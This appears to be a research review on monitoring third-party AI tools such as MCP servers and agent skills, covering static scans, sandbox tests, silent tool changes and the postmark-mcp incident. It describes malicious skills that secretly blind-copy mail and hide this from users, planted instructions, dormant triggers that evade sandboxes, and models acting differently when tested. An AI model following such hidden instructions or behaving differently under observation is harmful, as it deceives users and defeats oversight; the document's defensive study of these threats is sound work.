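# Behavioural monitoring of deployed AI tools: what it detects, what it costs and when it is justified

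## Third-party AI tools, and the difference between checking and monitoring them

An AI tool is software that contains an AI model or that an AI model calls. Many organisations use AI tools supplied by third parties and often cannot inspect their inner workings. Checks such as reading a tool's code or testing it in isolation take place before the tool is approved. Behavioural monitoring is repeated or continuous observation of what the tool does once it is in use.

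Some of these tools are products that people use directly, such as a transcription service or a hosted model, which runs on its maker's computers and is accessed over the internet. Others are add-ons for agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks in several steps by calling tools. These add-ons are mainly MCP servers or skills. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads and follows with its user's privileges.

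Both forms have spread quickly. In July 2026 the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) reported on its blog that the main software libraries for building MCP programs had close to half a billion downloads a month. Automated systems download libraries too, so the figure is only a rough sign of how many people use them. Skills are newer, but Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 of them from two public registries in January 2026, about three months after the format first appeared in Anthropic's coding agent.

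### How an agent finds and calls a tool

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* divides the work between a host, its clients and the servers. The host is the AI application in front of the user, such as a coding assistant. It runs one client for each server, and the client keeps up the connection. As Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out, a call then goes like this:

1. The client asks the server which tools it offers. For each tool the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal statement of the inputs that the tool accepts.
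2. The host gives the lists from all connected servers to the model. The model reads the descriptions and picks a tool that suits the user's request.
3. The client sends the server the tool's name and the arguments, for example a weather tool and "New York".
4. The server does the work and returns a result. The model reads it and decides what to do next.

The model never sees the tool's code during this exchange. It chooses a tool based on a description written by the tool's maker. The maker may also add annotations, which are optional labels that mark a tool as, for example, read-only or destructive. The specification requires clients to distrust these labels unless they trust the server, because a server can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files, as the maintainers explained in a March post on the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

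The list of tools can also change. Under the specification, servers should notify subscribed clients when it does, so notice of a change comes from the party that made it. *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) notes that clients have no built-in way to detect a changed definition. It also notes that the specification doesn't require anyone to log tool calls, so an organisation that wants a record has to arrange for one.

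Skills work without a server. According to Agent Skills, the format's own site, an agent first loads only each skill's name and description. When a task matches a description, the agent reads the full instructions and follows them, running bundled scripts where needed.

How much of a tool a customer can inspect depends largely on where it runs. A hosted model runs entirely on its maker's machines. The working part of a remote MCP server likewise runs "on the service's infrastructure", according to Google Cloud's *MCP server overview*. In both cases, the customer sees only the requests and the answers. Skills run on the user's own machine, and so do local MCP servers. Liu and colleagues contrast skills with MCP tools, whose code they place on separately administered servers, but this is true only of remote servers. Local tools are easier to examine because the user can read their files, but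 they are also closer to the user's data. A local program may also pass the main work to a service elsewhere, and a user who reads its files will not learn what that service does.

### Function and authority in three tools

How much a tool can hurt its users depends on its function and its authority. Its function is the job people use it for, including what people or systems do with its output. Its authority is everything it can read, change, send or trigger, whether or not the job needs it. A tool can pose a large risk through one and little through the other, as a unit converter, an email tool and a model that ranks patients' messages illustrate.

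The unit converter runs locally and converts miles to kilometres when an agent calls it. A wrong answer could matter if it ended up in an engineering drawing, but anyone can check the arithmetic. The converter's authority depends on how it is installed. It can do almost nothing except return a number if it runs in a process with no access to files or the network, but as an ordinary skill it inherits the user's privileges. One of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues found was a calculator with a harmless description, whose script contained a reverse shell, a connection that gives an attacker control of the user's machine.

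The email tool is a remote MCP server that an agent uses for office correspondence, but it can read every message in the mailbox and write to anyone in the owner's name. In their post on annotations, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol use an email search tool to argue that risk is a property of the whole session, because it depends on what other tools the agent has. They cite the programmer Simon Willison, who describes three capabilities that together make data theft possible, namely access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Untrusted content is dangerous because models cannot reliably tell their user's instructions from those an attacker has planted in a web page or a message. A tool that only searches mail provides the first two capabilities, since any stranger can put text into the mailbox, and a tool that also sends mail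 provides all three.

The ranking model sorts patients' messages to a clinic so that the most urgent come first. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this task built from 1,569 messages. A model reads two messages at a time, sometimes with parts of the patients' records, and judges which is more urgent. It compares every pair, which takes 435 comparisons for an inbox of 30, and the messages are then ranked by how many comparisons each one won. Suppose a clinic rents such a model from a company that hosts it. The model can read messages and records, which is a privacy matter, and it can return an order, but it cannot write to a patient or change a prescription.

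The ranking model has less authority than the email tool, but its function is much more consequential. Gatto and colleagues note that clinicians tend to read messages in the order the inbox presents them, so the order influences who gets an answer first. They also note that clinicians eventually get to every message, for example within two or three business days, so a bad ranking usually causes a delay. A two-day delay may be enough to seriously harm a patient who should be on the way to an emergency department. Labelling the tool "read-only" would be accurate but would not reveal that risk.

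### Static checks, sandbox tests and behavioural monitoring

In a static check, a person or a scanner examines a tool's code, text, permissions or documents without running the tool. *Auditable Agents* (2026) explains that a scan before deployment could reveal that an email-sending skill keeps no structured log of its calls, or that it lacks a version pin, which fixes a tool to one exact version so that updates need a new approval. Such findings expose gaps but do not prove that anything will go wrong once the skill runs. *SkillSentry* (2026) adds that static checks can be hard to interpret because the advertised task may itself need a sensitive operation, just as an email tool needs to send email, while the harmful path may be hidden behind a trigger.

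A sandbox test is a trial run in an isolated, recorded environment before approval. Liu and colleagues used both methods in turn. In the static stage, they searched scripts for patterns such as access to passwords or downloads of outside code, and used a language model to check the written instructions for hidden or manipulative commands. They then ran each suspicious skill several times, with varying inputs, in an isolated container with a limit of 60 seconds. They recorded its network traffic, file access and requests to the operating system, and planted fake credentials to see whether the skill would send them out. The static stage therefore gives evidence of what a script contains, while the sandbox stage gives evidence of what it did during that minute.

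The term behavioural monitoring is older than AI agents. IADC Lexicon's *Behavioral Monitoring* reproduces a definition from a 2015 US government cybersecurity glossary: observing the activities of users, systems and processes and measuring them against policies, baselines of normal activity, thresholds and trends. The measuring is the useful part of this definition, because a log that nobody compares with anything is little more than raw material for monitoring.

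Monitoring a third-party AI tool requires observing what the tool does and continuing to observe it once it is in use. Several worthwhile practices meet only one of these conditions.

A sandbox test observes behaviour, often in more detail than is possible in live use, but it ends before approval. Running the skill five times within the trial is therefore still checking rather than monitoring. To monitor the live tool, the customer could send it scheduled test inputs, known as probe queries, and compare the answers with earlier ones.

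A weekly rescan of a skill's code has the opposite shortcoming, because it is repeated but each scan is still a static check. It will catch an edited file but miss an unedited script that has fetched new instructions from the internet. Comparing a tool's description from one day to the next is sensible but has the same limitation, since it covers only text.

An uptime alarm contacts a server every minute or so and alerts staff if it gets no answer. It would not detect that an email server was copying every message to a stranger, as long as the server kept answering. People can easily mistake these alarms for behavioural monitoring because they run continuously.

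Approval prompts are harder to classify as checking or monitoring. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person be able to refuse any tool call, and that the application show the inputs before sending them. The person therefore repeatedly sees what the agent sends to the tool in real use. They cannot see what a remote server then does with the request, so the prompts provide better evidence about the agent than about the tool.

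### NIST's definition and its six categories

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a wider definition in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The paper counts any type of measurement as monitoring, from tracking to data collection, and the measurement may be continuous. The post-deployment period starts when a system enters "at least partial working operation". The paper covers only the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, not effects on the economy or society as a whole. The weekly rescan and the uptime alarm both qualify under this definition, though neither shows what a tool does with its access.

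The survey began with 23 papers, from which staff drafted a set of categories, consulting three language models. In April and May 2025 they held two small workshops to gather practitioners' questions and concerns, and a larger one where participants vetted the draft categories. NIST gives the total attendance as over 250, although its figures for the separate workshops (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. The reading list grew to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted statements from the papers and the workshops into six categories. The result describes what practitioners and researchers talk about, including their complaints about poor visibility and high cost, but does not measure how well any kind of monitoring works.

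| Category | NIST's question | What a customer might ask of the email tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Does a search still find the right messages? |
| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Does the server answer, and how fast? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | Can staff tell which replies an agent wrote? |
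| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Does mail go to addresses that nobody chose? |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Does the maker keep the mail only as long as the law allows? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Little that a single customer could measure |

Behavioural monitoring of a bought tool falls mainly under functionality and security. Uptime belongs to the operational category, where NIST's codebook places questions about downtime. Security is a slightly awkward fit because Rao and colleagues define it by where a system is vulnerable to attack, whereas a malicious add-on is itself the attack. They also acknowledge that the categories overlap. Whether clinicians follow the ranking model's order without checking it is a human factors question, and the answer determines how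 much damage a fault in functionality can do. Workshop participants asked whether monitoring should depend on the level of risk or the particular use, which NIST lists as an open question.

### Assurance

Checks and monitoring both aim to provide assurance, meaning justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a tool behaves as its use requires. NIST's glossary includes a definition from a 2019 international standard, "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved", with a note that assurance usually relates to specific claims.

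The claim "the email tool is safe" is too vague to test. A testable claim would be "the tool sends mail only when the agent asks, and only to the address in the request", because an observer could catch the tool doing otherwise. A sandbox test supports that claim for the inputs tried, on the day of the test. To extend it to next month, the customer needs either a reason to think that the tool will not change or fresh observations. That reason is fairly easy to give for a unit converter with a pinned version and no network access. It is harder to give for the clinic's rented model, which runs on the maker's machines, because the clinic cannot stop it changing unless the maker offers a fixed version. Clinicians also differ by specialty and experience over what counts as urgent, so the clinic has to decide whose judgement the model should match before anyone can gather evidence that it ranks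 messages correctly.

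## What checks before use can and cannot show

Static checks and sandbox tests produce different kinds of evidence. Neither replaces the other, and both leave some behaviour unexamined. Most of the research is on skills, because researchers can download them in bulk and apply both methods.

### How static checks work

The simplest static check is pattern matching. A scanner searches the files for text that often appears in attacks, such as a command that downloads a script and immediately runs it. Most of these operations also have innocent uses. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, tested a set of patterns on 200 hand-labelled skills. The patterns caught 91% of the vulnerable skills, a category that includes careless as well as malicious code, but 29% of the skills they flagged were harmless. When a language model then reviewed the flagged skills, the share of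 false alarms fell to 13%, but the share of vulnerable skills caught fell to 82.5%.

Data-flow tracing follows sensitive data through a program. The scanner marks where the data enters, for example when a script opens a password file, and tracks it through each step that copies or encodes it. If the data reaches an exit, such as a web request, the scanner raises an alarm. This distinguishes a script that sends out passwords from one that reads a password and separately downloads a weather report.

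A skill's malicious behaviour can be split between its instructions and its code. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for editing presentations whose instructions tell the agent to run a backup script after saving the file. The script uploads the file to a fixed outside server. The backup step looks routine in the instructions, and many legitimate scripts upload files, so neither part is clearly malicious by itself. Zhao and colleagues' scanner translates the instructions into simple program statements, joins them to the script and traces data across both. On a test set of 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills, it caught 95% of the malicious ones, averaged over five language models, and 80% of its alarms were correct.

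A language model can also check whether the instructions are harmful, which matters because much of the danger in skills is in ordinary prose. Liu and colleagues, who collected the 98,380 skills from public registries, found that 84% of the vulnerabilities in the skills they confirmed as malicious were in the instruction file and only 8.5% were in executable code. One email skill included an instruction for the agent to blind-copy messages to an attacker and not mention it to the user, which a rule about dangerous code would not catch.

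False documentation can also mislead a scanner that uses a model to read skills. *SkillSentry* describes a skill whose documentation said it would delete temporary files only after the user confirmed. A model-based scanner relied on that statement and passed the skill. The script had no confirmation step, and it deleted decoy files when the researchers' system ran it.

### What a sandbox records

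A program's requests to the operating system, called system calls, show which files it opened and which other programs it started. Network traffic shows which addresses it contacted. A tester can also compare the machine's files before and after the run. If the tester plants fake credentials, finding one in outgoing traffic is especially strong evidence of theft, because the advertised task has no use for them. Liu and colleagues sent a skill to human reviewers if it transmitted a fake credential, contacted an undocumented address, unpacked hidden code or unexpectedly used administrator rights.

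System-call records are hard to interpret without normal activity to compare them with. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested a standard rule engine on system calls from agent sessions. The engine flagged every session, including the harmless ones, because its default rules were meant for servers and matched the coding agent's normal activity.

*SkillSentry* deals with this by running each task with and without the skill and discarding any effect that occurs both times. It then repeats both runs with a decoy added, such as a file that the skill's code appears to look for. When the researchers left out the runs without the skill, the false alarm rate on harmless skills rose from about 3% to 10%.

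A test run in which nothing happens is weak evidence of safety, because the suspicious code may never have started. *SkillSentry* marks such a run as unresolved. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), an analysis of 10,121 MCP servers, similarly counts a finding as unconfirmed if the sandbox lacks something the code needs to run, though the finding may still be correct.

### From 98,380 skills to 157 confirmed cases

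The study by Liu and colleagues narrowed its collection in three stages:

1. Pattern matching and a language model flagged 4,287 of the 98,380 skills, or 4.4%. The researchers set the other 94,093 aside as likely harmless.
2. They ran all 4,287 in a sandbox, where 762 did at least one suspicious thing.
3. Two of the authors independently examined the logs and code of all 762. They counted a skill as malicious only if both judged this at least probable, and 157 met that standard.

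The reviewers judged only about one in five of the skills that behaved suspiciously to be malicious. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools whose normal work resembles an attack, such as credential managers and programs for testing a network's defences. The registries later removed all 157 confirmed malicious skills, which gives the reviewers' judgement some outside support. One publisher had produced 85 of the 157 from a single template, so the confirmed cases are less varied than they might appear.

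The paper reports a precision of 99.6%, meaning that almost everything labelled malicious was malicious. This figure includes the manual review. Counting every skill with a runtime indicator as malicious would have given a precision of about 21%, based on the reviewers' verdicts.

The test behind the 99.6% was also fairly easy. Its 150 harmless skills came from those that had matched no suspicious pattern, so they probably included few of the security tools that are hard to classify. Its 150 malicious skills came from the 157 that the process had already confirmed. The reported numbers are also slightly inconsistent. An average of 0.6 false alarms in each of five test rounds makes three in all, which would put precision at 98% at most.

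Two researchers examined a random sample of 413 of the 4,130 flagged skills that the reviewers did not confirm as malicious. They classed 93.2% of the sample as dormant malware, whose triggers had not fired during the 60-second runs. If the same share holds for all 4,130, about 3,850 more skills are malicious, roughly 25 times the confirmed number.

This estimate is based on reading code, since nobody saw these skills do any harm. Ordinary software also does some things only at certain times or on certain machines, so finding a condition in a script does not prove that the script is malicious. The claim in the paper's main text, that the skills "contained dormant triggers", is more cautious than the one in its appendix.

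The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the paper's description of most of the 605 suspicious but unconfirmed skills as benign. That would make at least 7% of the 4,130 benign, yet the paper classes only 4.9% of the sample as legitimate tools. The sample does suggest that a 60-second run leaves many conditional paths untested, though how many of those paths are malicious is unknown.

### Where static and sandbox evidence disagree

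That study ran only the skills that had already failed a static check, so it cannot show what a sandbox would have found among the rest. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) selected skills for the sandbox without regard to earlier suspicion. They examined 6,309 listings from two marketplaces in July and August 2026 and ran all but three. They counted threats (signs of malicious intent) separately from risks (ways even a well-intentioned skill exposes its user to harm).

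| Flagged by | Threats | Risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both methods | 11 | 978 |
| Static check only | 292 | 1,653 |
| Sandbox only | 33 | 708 |
| Either method | 336 | 3,339 |

The static check and the sandbox rarely found threats in the same listings. The static check found threats in 303 listings and the sandbox in 44, but only 11 listings were in both groups. The overlap was larger for risks, but still only 29% of the listings that either method flagged.

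Much of the difference between the static check and the sandbox comes from what each can observe. A skill's files contain all its written branches, including those for unusual requests, but a run takes only one route through them. Pandey and colleagues found evidence in half of the listings that they could run commands on the user's machine, but saw only about one in twelve do so. The static check flagged unvetted third-party components in 703 listings, while the sandbox flagged them in one. A skill can name such a component without using it during a short trial.

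Running a skill can also reveal things that its text does not show. For example, a script may build a web address from the user's input, so the destination appears only when the script runs. The sandbox was better than the static check at detecting problems that spread from one component to another, flagging 730 listings compared with 526.

The counts are less reliable as a measure of how much each method misses. Most listings ran only once, without a comparison run that left out the skill, so some of the recorded activity may have come from the agent rather than the skill. In the smaller group with comparison runs, the agent ran commands and read its environment even without the skill. Different AI models judged the two kinds of evidence, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between the models. When the researchers rescanned 89 listings, the verdict stayed the same for 84%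 of them.

It is also not known how many of the flagged threats were real. The sandbox reported only three types of threat, and two of those were already known to cause false alarms. Three of the five authors work for Metano Labs, which built and operates the scanner, and no outside party evaluated it. The authors read every file in 140 randomly chosen listings from the group without a threat verdict and found no missed threats. That puts the likely share of listings with missed threats in this group below about 2%, but it is little evidence about harm that a careful reader would also overlook.

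### Known blind spots and combined scanners

Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured how well a static scanner detects different types of attack in *SkillsMetric*. Their scanner looks for dangerous keywords, data that appears to be encoded, suspicious data flows, unusual combinations of software libraries, and differences between what a skill declares and what its code does. It adds these signals into a single score. They tested it on 266 malicious skills, most of which they made by inserting an attack into a real, harmless skill.

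The scanner caught 26 of the 28 skills that stole data but only 8 of the 29 that ran a script downloaded from elsewhere. It caught 5 of the 12 that used plain-language instructions to turn the agent against its user, and none of the 11 that damaged the user's files or system. These are small numbers of artificial attacks, so the rates are rough. The scanner missed all 11 destructive skills because the command that deletes a user's project folder is the same one that a legitimate cleanup script uses, and a rule against it would flag many harmless skills.

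The scanner also raises false alarms. When Chen and colleagues ran it on the instruction files of 138,133 real skills, most of the highest scores went to legitimate security tools.

Some blind spots are gaps in a particular scanner. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) reports tests of a static analyser and a sandbox on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The static analyser caught both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript ones, because it could not properly parse JavaScript. The sandbox caught all nine. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) combines data-flow tracing with a check at runtime. It raised no false alarms on 130 servers without known flaws and missed 10 of 130 vulnerable ones because it did not yet cover their types of flaw. Better software could close these gaps, but it could not distinguish a malicious deletion from a legitimate one without information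 about what the user wanted.

Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, measured what each kind of evidence contributes to a combined scanner. They gave the same set of language models different evidence about 140 skills, 80 malicious and 60 labelled harmless.

| Evidence given to the models | Malicious skills found (of 80) | False alarms (of 60) |
| --- | --- | --- |
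| Skill content | 54 | 21 |
| Skill content and static findings | 28 | 3 |
| Skill content and sandbox record | 63 | 5 |
| Skill content and both | 68 | 5 |

Adding the static findings alone led the models to raise fewer false alarms but find only half as many malicious skills. Adding the sandbox record improved both results, and using both kinds of evidence worked best. The existing scanners that Truong-Le and colleagues tested wrongly flagged between 17 and 49 of the same 60 harmless skills.

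*SkillSentry* appears to give a contrary result. On two sets of harmful and harmless skills, its sandbox runs found only 8% and 4% of the harmful ones when the runs were not guided by the code. Using static evidence alone, it found 80% and 84%, and the full method found about 95%.

The difference probably comes from what each team counts as sandbox evidence. In Truong-Le and colleagues' sandbox, an AI agent reads the skill's files, skips dangerous steps and records what it skipped. Its record therefore includes much that a careful reader could find without running anything. *SkillSentry* accepts as evidence only effects that actually occurred. Both methods work best when someone or something reads the files first and uses them to decide what to run.

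Even the best combination in the table missed 12 of the 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5 of the 60 harmless ones, or about 8%. At that rate, it would produce many false alarms in a public registry, where malicious skills are much rarer than in the test. Liu and colleagues confirmed only 0.16% of their collection as malicious.

### The argument for monitoring

The fact that checks miss things is not enough to justify monitoring, since the remedy might be a better check. The argument for monitoring is that some behaviour will escape even a good check, and it rests on three premises:

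1. Some behaviour depends on the time, the place or the input, so a trial can end without triggering it.
2. Some of the code behind a tool is never shown to its user, so the user cannot read it in advance.
3. Some models behave differently when they suspect a test, so their results in a trial may not carry over to real use.

**Time, place and input.** There is good evidence that some skills do harm only under certain conditions. Liu and colleagues describe one that downloads a second program only if it has administrator rights, the machine's name suggests a production system and it is outside working hours. They found two others that stay inactive until they receive a codeword. They also classed 1.9% of the sample of 413 unconfirmed skills as attacks that store something in one session and use it in a later one, which no single-session trial could catch. The presentation skill that Zhao and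 colleagues describe is a milder case. It uploads a file only if the user edits an existing presentation, so a trial that creates a new one would miss the theft.

These cases do not show that hidden triggers are common. A reader can often find the condition in the files, as the researchers did, and a tester can then recreate it, as *SkillSentry* does with its decoys. For local code, conditional behaviour is therefore mainly a reason to read more carefully and test more widely. Monitoring becomes more useful when there are too many conditions to recreate, or when the condition depends on something outside the files. Its advantage is that it watches the tool on the real machine, with real data and at all hours.

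Behaviour can also depend on input without any malicious intent. The clinic's ranking model may handle most messages well but underrate an emergency that a patient describes in an unusual way. That condition is not written in a script where a reader could find it. The clinic can test the model on a sample of past messages, but the sample may not include any that trigger a rare kind of failure.

Users never see the code of hosted models or of remote servers such as the email tool. *VIPER-MCP* shows why this matters, since an assessment based on descriptions missed many real flaws in how data moved through the server's code.

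Some local tools can also change their behaviour after a check. In the skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious, the most common technique was downloading and running outside code, which accounted for 159 of the 632 vulnerabilities. A static check finds the download command, and a sandbox records what the outside server delivered on the day of the test. The server can deliver different code the following week, even if the skill has not been updated.

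Hidden code also limits monitoring. If the email server secretly copies each message after receiving it, the customer's record will show only a normal request and a normal answer. The case for monitoring therefore also depends on whether the customer can observe the harmful behaviour when it happens. Customers often can if a skill runs on their own machine, where they can watch its files and network connections. With a remote tool, they can do so only if the harm shows in the answers or somewhere else they can watch.

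Some AI models behave differently when they detect signs of a test, so a good trial result may overstate how well they behave in use. Ordinary malicious code can also be written to stay inactive in a sandbox. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed attacks for this reason, but they give no count of such cases. If this concern is sound, it is a reason to prefer observing the tool's real work to any staged test. Scheduled probe queries would have the same weakness as a sandbox if the model could distinguish them from ordinary requests.

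The premises give good reason to think that checks before use cannot show how every tool will behave. That reason is much weaker when a tool's code is short and all of it is open to inspection. For example, a person can read the few lines of an offline unit converter in a minute, and if its version is fixed, months of monitoring would add very little.

Static checks also find problems that monitoring might never reveal. Through manual review, Pandey and colleagues found a group of skills that included a setup script able to make lasting changes to the agent's configuration. None of the skills' other files mentioned the script, and the researchers' automated static scanner does not yet look for such scripts. The script never ran in the sandbox tests, and a monitor would have nothing to observe until it ran. A static check can also show that a skill is able to both read credentials and contact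 the internet. A customer can act on that finding before the tool touches any real data, whereas a monitor can report a theft only once it has begun.

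## How tools change after they are approved

An approval applies to a tool as it was when someone checked it, but the tool may change afterwards. A silent change is one that alters a tool's behaviour but not its name, without anyone telling the user. Most changes are probably ordinary maintenance. Security researchers call the hostile kind a rug pull. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes a rug pull as a change in behaviour after an initial audit.

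Customers have two simple defences. They can pin the version, which keeps an installed tool on the release they approved. They can also record a hash at approval, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file or a definition. Editing even one character changes the hash, so a customer can detect a change by comparing the current hash with the recorded one. The comparison does not show what changed or whether it matters.

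### Five forms of change

| Form of change | Does a version pin stop it? | Does a stored hash reveal it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New version of a package | Yes | Yes, if the hash covers the package |
| Reworded tool description | Only for a local tool | Yes, if the hash covers the whole definition |
| Changed dependency | Only with a lockfile | Only if the hash covers everything installed |
| Redirected address | Only if the user also fixes the address | Yes, if the hash covers the address |
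| Changed behaviour on the maker's server | No | No |

**New versions.** Many users do not fix the versions of the packages they install, so the next installation or update can bring in a newer release without anyone choosing it. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined public code repositories that contain configuration files for coding agents. Of the 1,063 assembled setups with MCP configuration, 24.5% named at least one package without fixing its version. The researchers looked for repositories that advertise agent tooling and did not observe what ran on anyone's machine, so the figure is only a rough guide to wider practice.

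**Reworded descriptions.** A new description can change which tool a model picks, even if the code stays the same. A local server's description usually comes with its package, so pinning the package version also fixes the description. A remote server can send a new description at any time, and the customer needs to compare hashes to notice. The hash should also cover the input schema. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) tested an older version of the scanner mcp-scan that hashed only the description. In the test, the scanner raised no warning when a file-reading tool was given a new argument for an outside web address without changing its description.

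**Changed dependencies.** Most packages rely on other packages, and many accept a range of versions. Reinstalling the same pinned release can therefore bring in different code. A lockfile prevents this by recording the exact version of every package in the installation.

**Redirected addresses.** The maker of a remote server can list a new address under the old name. A customer who stored the original address will notice the difference. But if the maker keeps the address and moves the service to another machine, neither a pin nor a hash will reveal the move.

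**Changes on the maker's server.** The maker can change what a remote tool does without altering its name, description, schema or address. Some local packages have the same weakness because they fetch part of their answers from the maker. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) found 52 packages that put advertisements into the results they return to agents. In 22 of them, the paid links came from the operator's server, so the operator could replace the links without changing the package or its hash. The researchers measured the packages only once, so the study shows how such a change could happen but not how often it does.

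### How often registry entries change

The official MCP registry is a public directory where makers list their servers. Each entry gives a short description and the package to install or the address to connect to, but not the tool definitions. Studies of the registry therefore measure changes in what makers advertise, and a tool's behaviour can change while its entry stays the same.

In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) reconstructed 120 snapshots of the registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026, when it grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers. Bharti hashed each server's whole entry and its description separately, and counted a change whenever a hash differed from the previous one. The hashes never changed for 75.2% of the servers. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed, but only 3.3% of descriptions did.

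The most active 5% of servers produced 61% of the changes, so the daily rate is a misleading guide to how many servers change over a month. On a typical day, about 1.5% of entries changed. If every change were equally likely to affect any server, the share changed after 30 days would be 1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰, or about 36%. That is three times the measured share, because many changes came from servers that had already changed.

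Bharti tested rechecking the servers that had changed most often. The top 5% by earlier changes included only about 20% of the already listed servers whose descriptions later changed, because few servers had any earlier description change to rank on. This selection also missed new servers, which change more often than old ones. Bharti instead recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes, with a periodic sweep of the whole registry. A customer with a dozen tools can hash them all.

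*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), a census of 21,643 servers published in September, used the registry's version history. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one and found that 51.1% had changed their description, packages or addresses. In 40.6%, the meaning or destination changed while every identifier stayed the same, which Kraishan calls a silent change. In 4.2%, or 370 servers, the listed address moved to a different host.

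The 40.6% figure covers only servers with more than one version. Any rewritten description counts as a silent change, however small the edit, and descriptions changed in 36.4% of these servers. Across the whole registry, about 17% of servers had a silent change and 1.7% moved host. Kraishan does not claim that the moves were malicious and considers most of them "surely routine migrations", but neither the registry nor a client can tell a migration from a takeover.

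Kraishan's figures look much higher than Bharti's mainly because Kraishan selected servers that had already released a second version and looked back over as much as eleven months. Bharti followed all the servers listed on a given date for a fixed period, so Bharti's figures are a better guide to how soon an approved entry is likely to change.

Kraishan also reports that, among servers that changed, the median time to first change was zero days, and infers that a typical review at installation is out of date the same day. That would be true only if the user reviewed one of those servers on the day it first appeared. A user who installs it a month later reviews a version that already includes the early changes.

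Frequent changes may still be a useful warning sign. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious finding in Kraishan's security scan, although only 56% of a hand-checked sample of the scan's findings were correct. The association does not show that changes cause weaknesses. Kraishan thinks careless development probably leads to both.

### How often published packages change

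Researchers can study changes to the tools themselves more closely when servers are distributed as packages, because they can install old releases and compare them. For *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 9,273 versions of 515 servers from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. By the latest versions, the makers had modified 32.5% of the servers' original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%, or 54.6% in all. The packages averaged 18 versions each and their histories differed in length, so these percentages are not monthly or yearly rates. Rewording a description was also one of the most common changes.

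Even well-meant changes can disrupt an agent's work. The same team used a language model to make realistic updates to 123 servers and gave agents the same tasks before and after the updates. Task performance fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding or modifying tools lowered performance the most, while removing redundant ones made almost no difference.

Ameur and colleagues asked more narrowly whether updates give agents more authority than the user approved. They installed 604 releases of 39 server packages, published between January 2025 and September 2026, and compared each release with the next one in their sample. They found 1,197 changes to tools' input schemas. Of these, 580 were backward compatible, meaning that the new schema accepts every call the old one accepted.

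A backward-compatible update can still let an agent do new things. For example, Desktop Commander has a tool that runs commands on the user's machine. One release added an argument that lets the agent choose which shell, or command interpreter, runs them. Old calls still worked, but command restrictions that a user wrote for one shell might not work in another.

Of the 580 compatible changes, 412 widened the accepted inputs. Many of these were minor, such as a new option for limiting the number of results. Two authors separately judged which arguments carry authority, meaning that they can change what the tool acts on, where it sends data, whose account it uses or how it runs. A third author settled their disagreements. They concluded that at least 76 changes added or widened such an argument.

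Those 76 changes show that the problem exists in popular tools, but not how common it is, because the researchers chose official servers and heavily downloaded third-party ones. An automatic labeller that looked for telling argument names flagged 84 changes, and the researchers confirmed 66 of them. All 84 were in third-party packages, and two packages accounted for 62 of the 84.

Skills seem to change less often, although the evidence is thinner. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) examined software-engineering skills on the ClawHub marketplace and found that most received no update after their first release. Some skills with many versions had been re-released without substantive changes. A version number is therefore a poor guide to how much a skill has changed, but a hash of its folder shows whether anything has changed. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) found that many changes refine or complete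 a skill, while work on verification and security lags behind.

A tool can change without a person writing or reading the change. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) traced the histories of 3,159 skills and found the signature of an AI agent or bot on over a third of the recorded revisions. Other changes in the same repositories had these signatures at a similar rate.

### What these studies say about live behaviour

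Registry entries and packages show what a maker has published, but someone has to call a running tool repeatedly to learn whether its answers have changed. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for eleven weeks in *ProbeID* and found changed responses in 7 of 59 tools, even though the version pins were unchanged. Three of the seven changed after a reinstall with an unpinned dependency.

Remote servers also fail outright. In weekly tests by Liu, Hu and colleagues, the share of remote servers that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% over twelve weeks. An uptime alarm would detect most of these failures.

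### The postmark-mcp case

Postmark, a service that companies use to send email, publishes an official MCP server on GitHub. In September 2025 a developer copied that code and published it on npm as "postmark-mcp". The first fifteen versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied the developer on every email the tool sent.

The first-hand report comes from Koi, a security company that sells a service for detecting such packages. Koi contacted the developer, who did not reply but deleted the package from npm. The deletion did not remove the package from users' machines where it was already installed, so it could keep copying their mail. Postmark said it had no involvement in the package and had not published its MCP server on npm before the incident.

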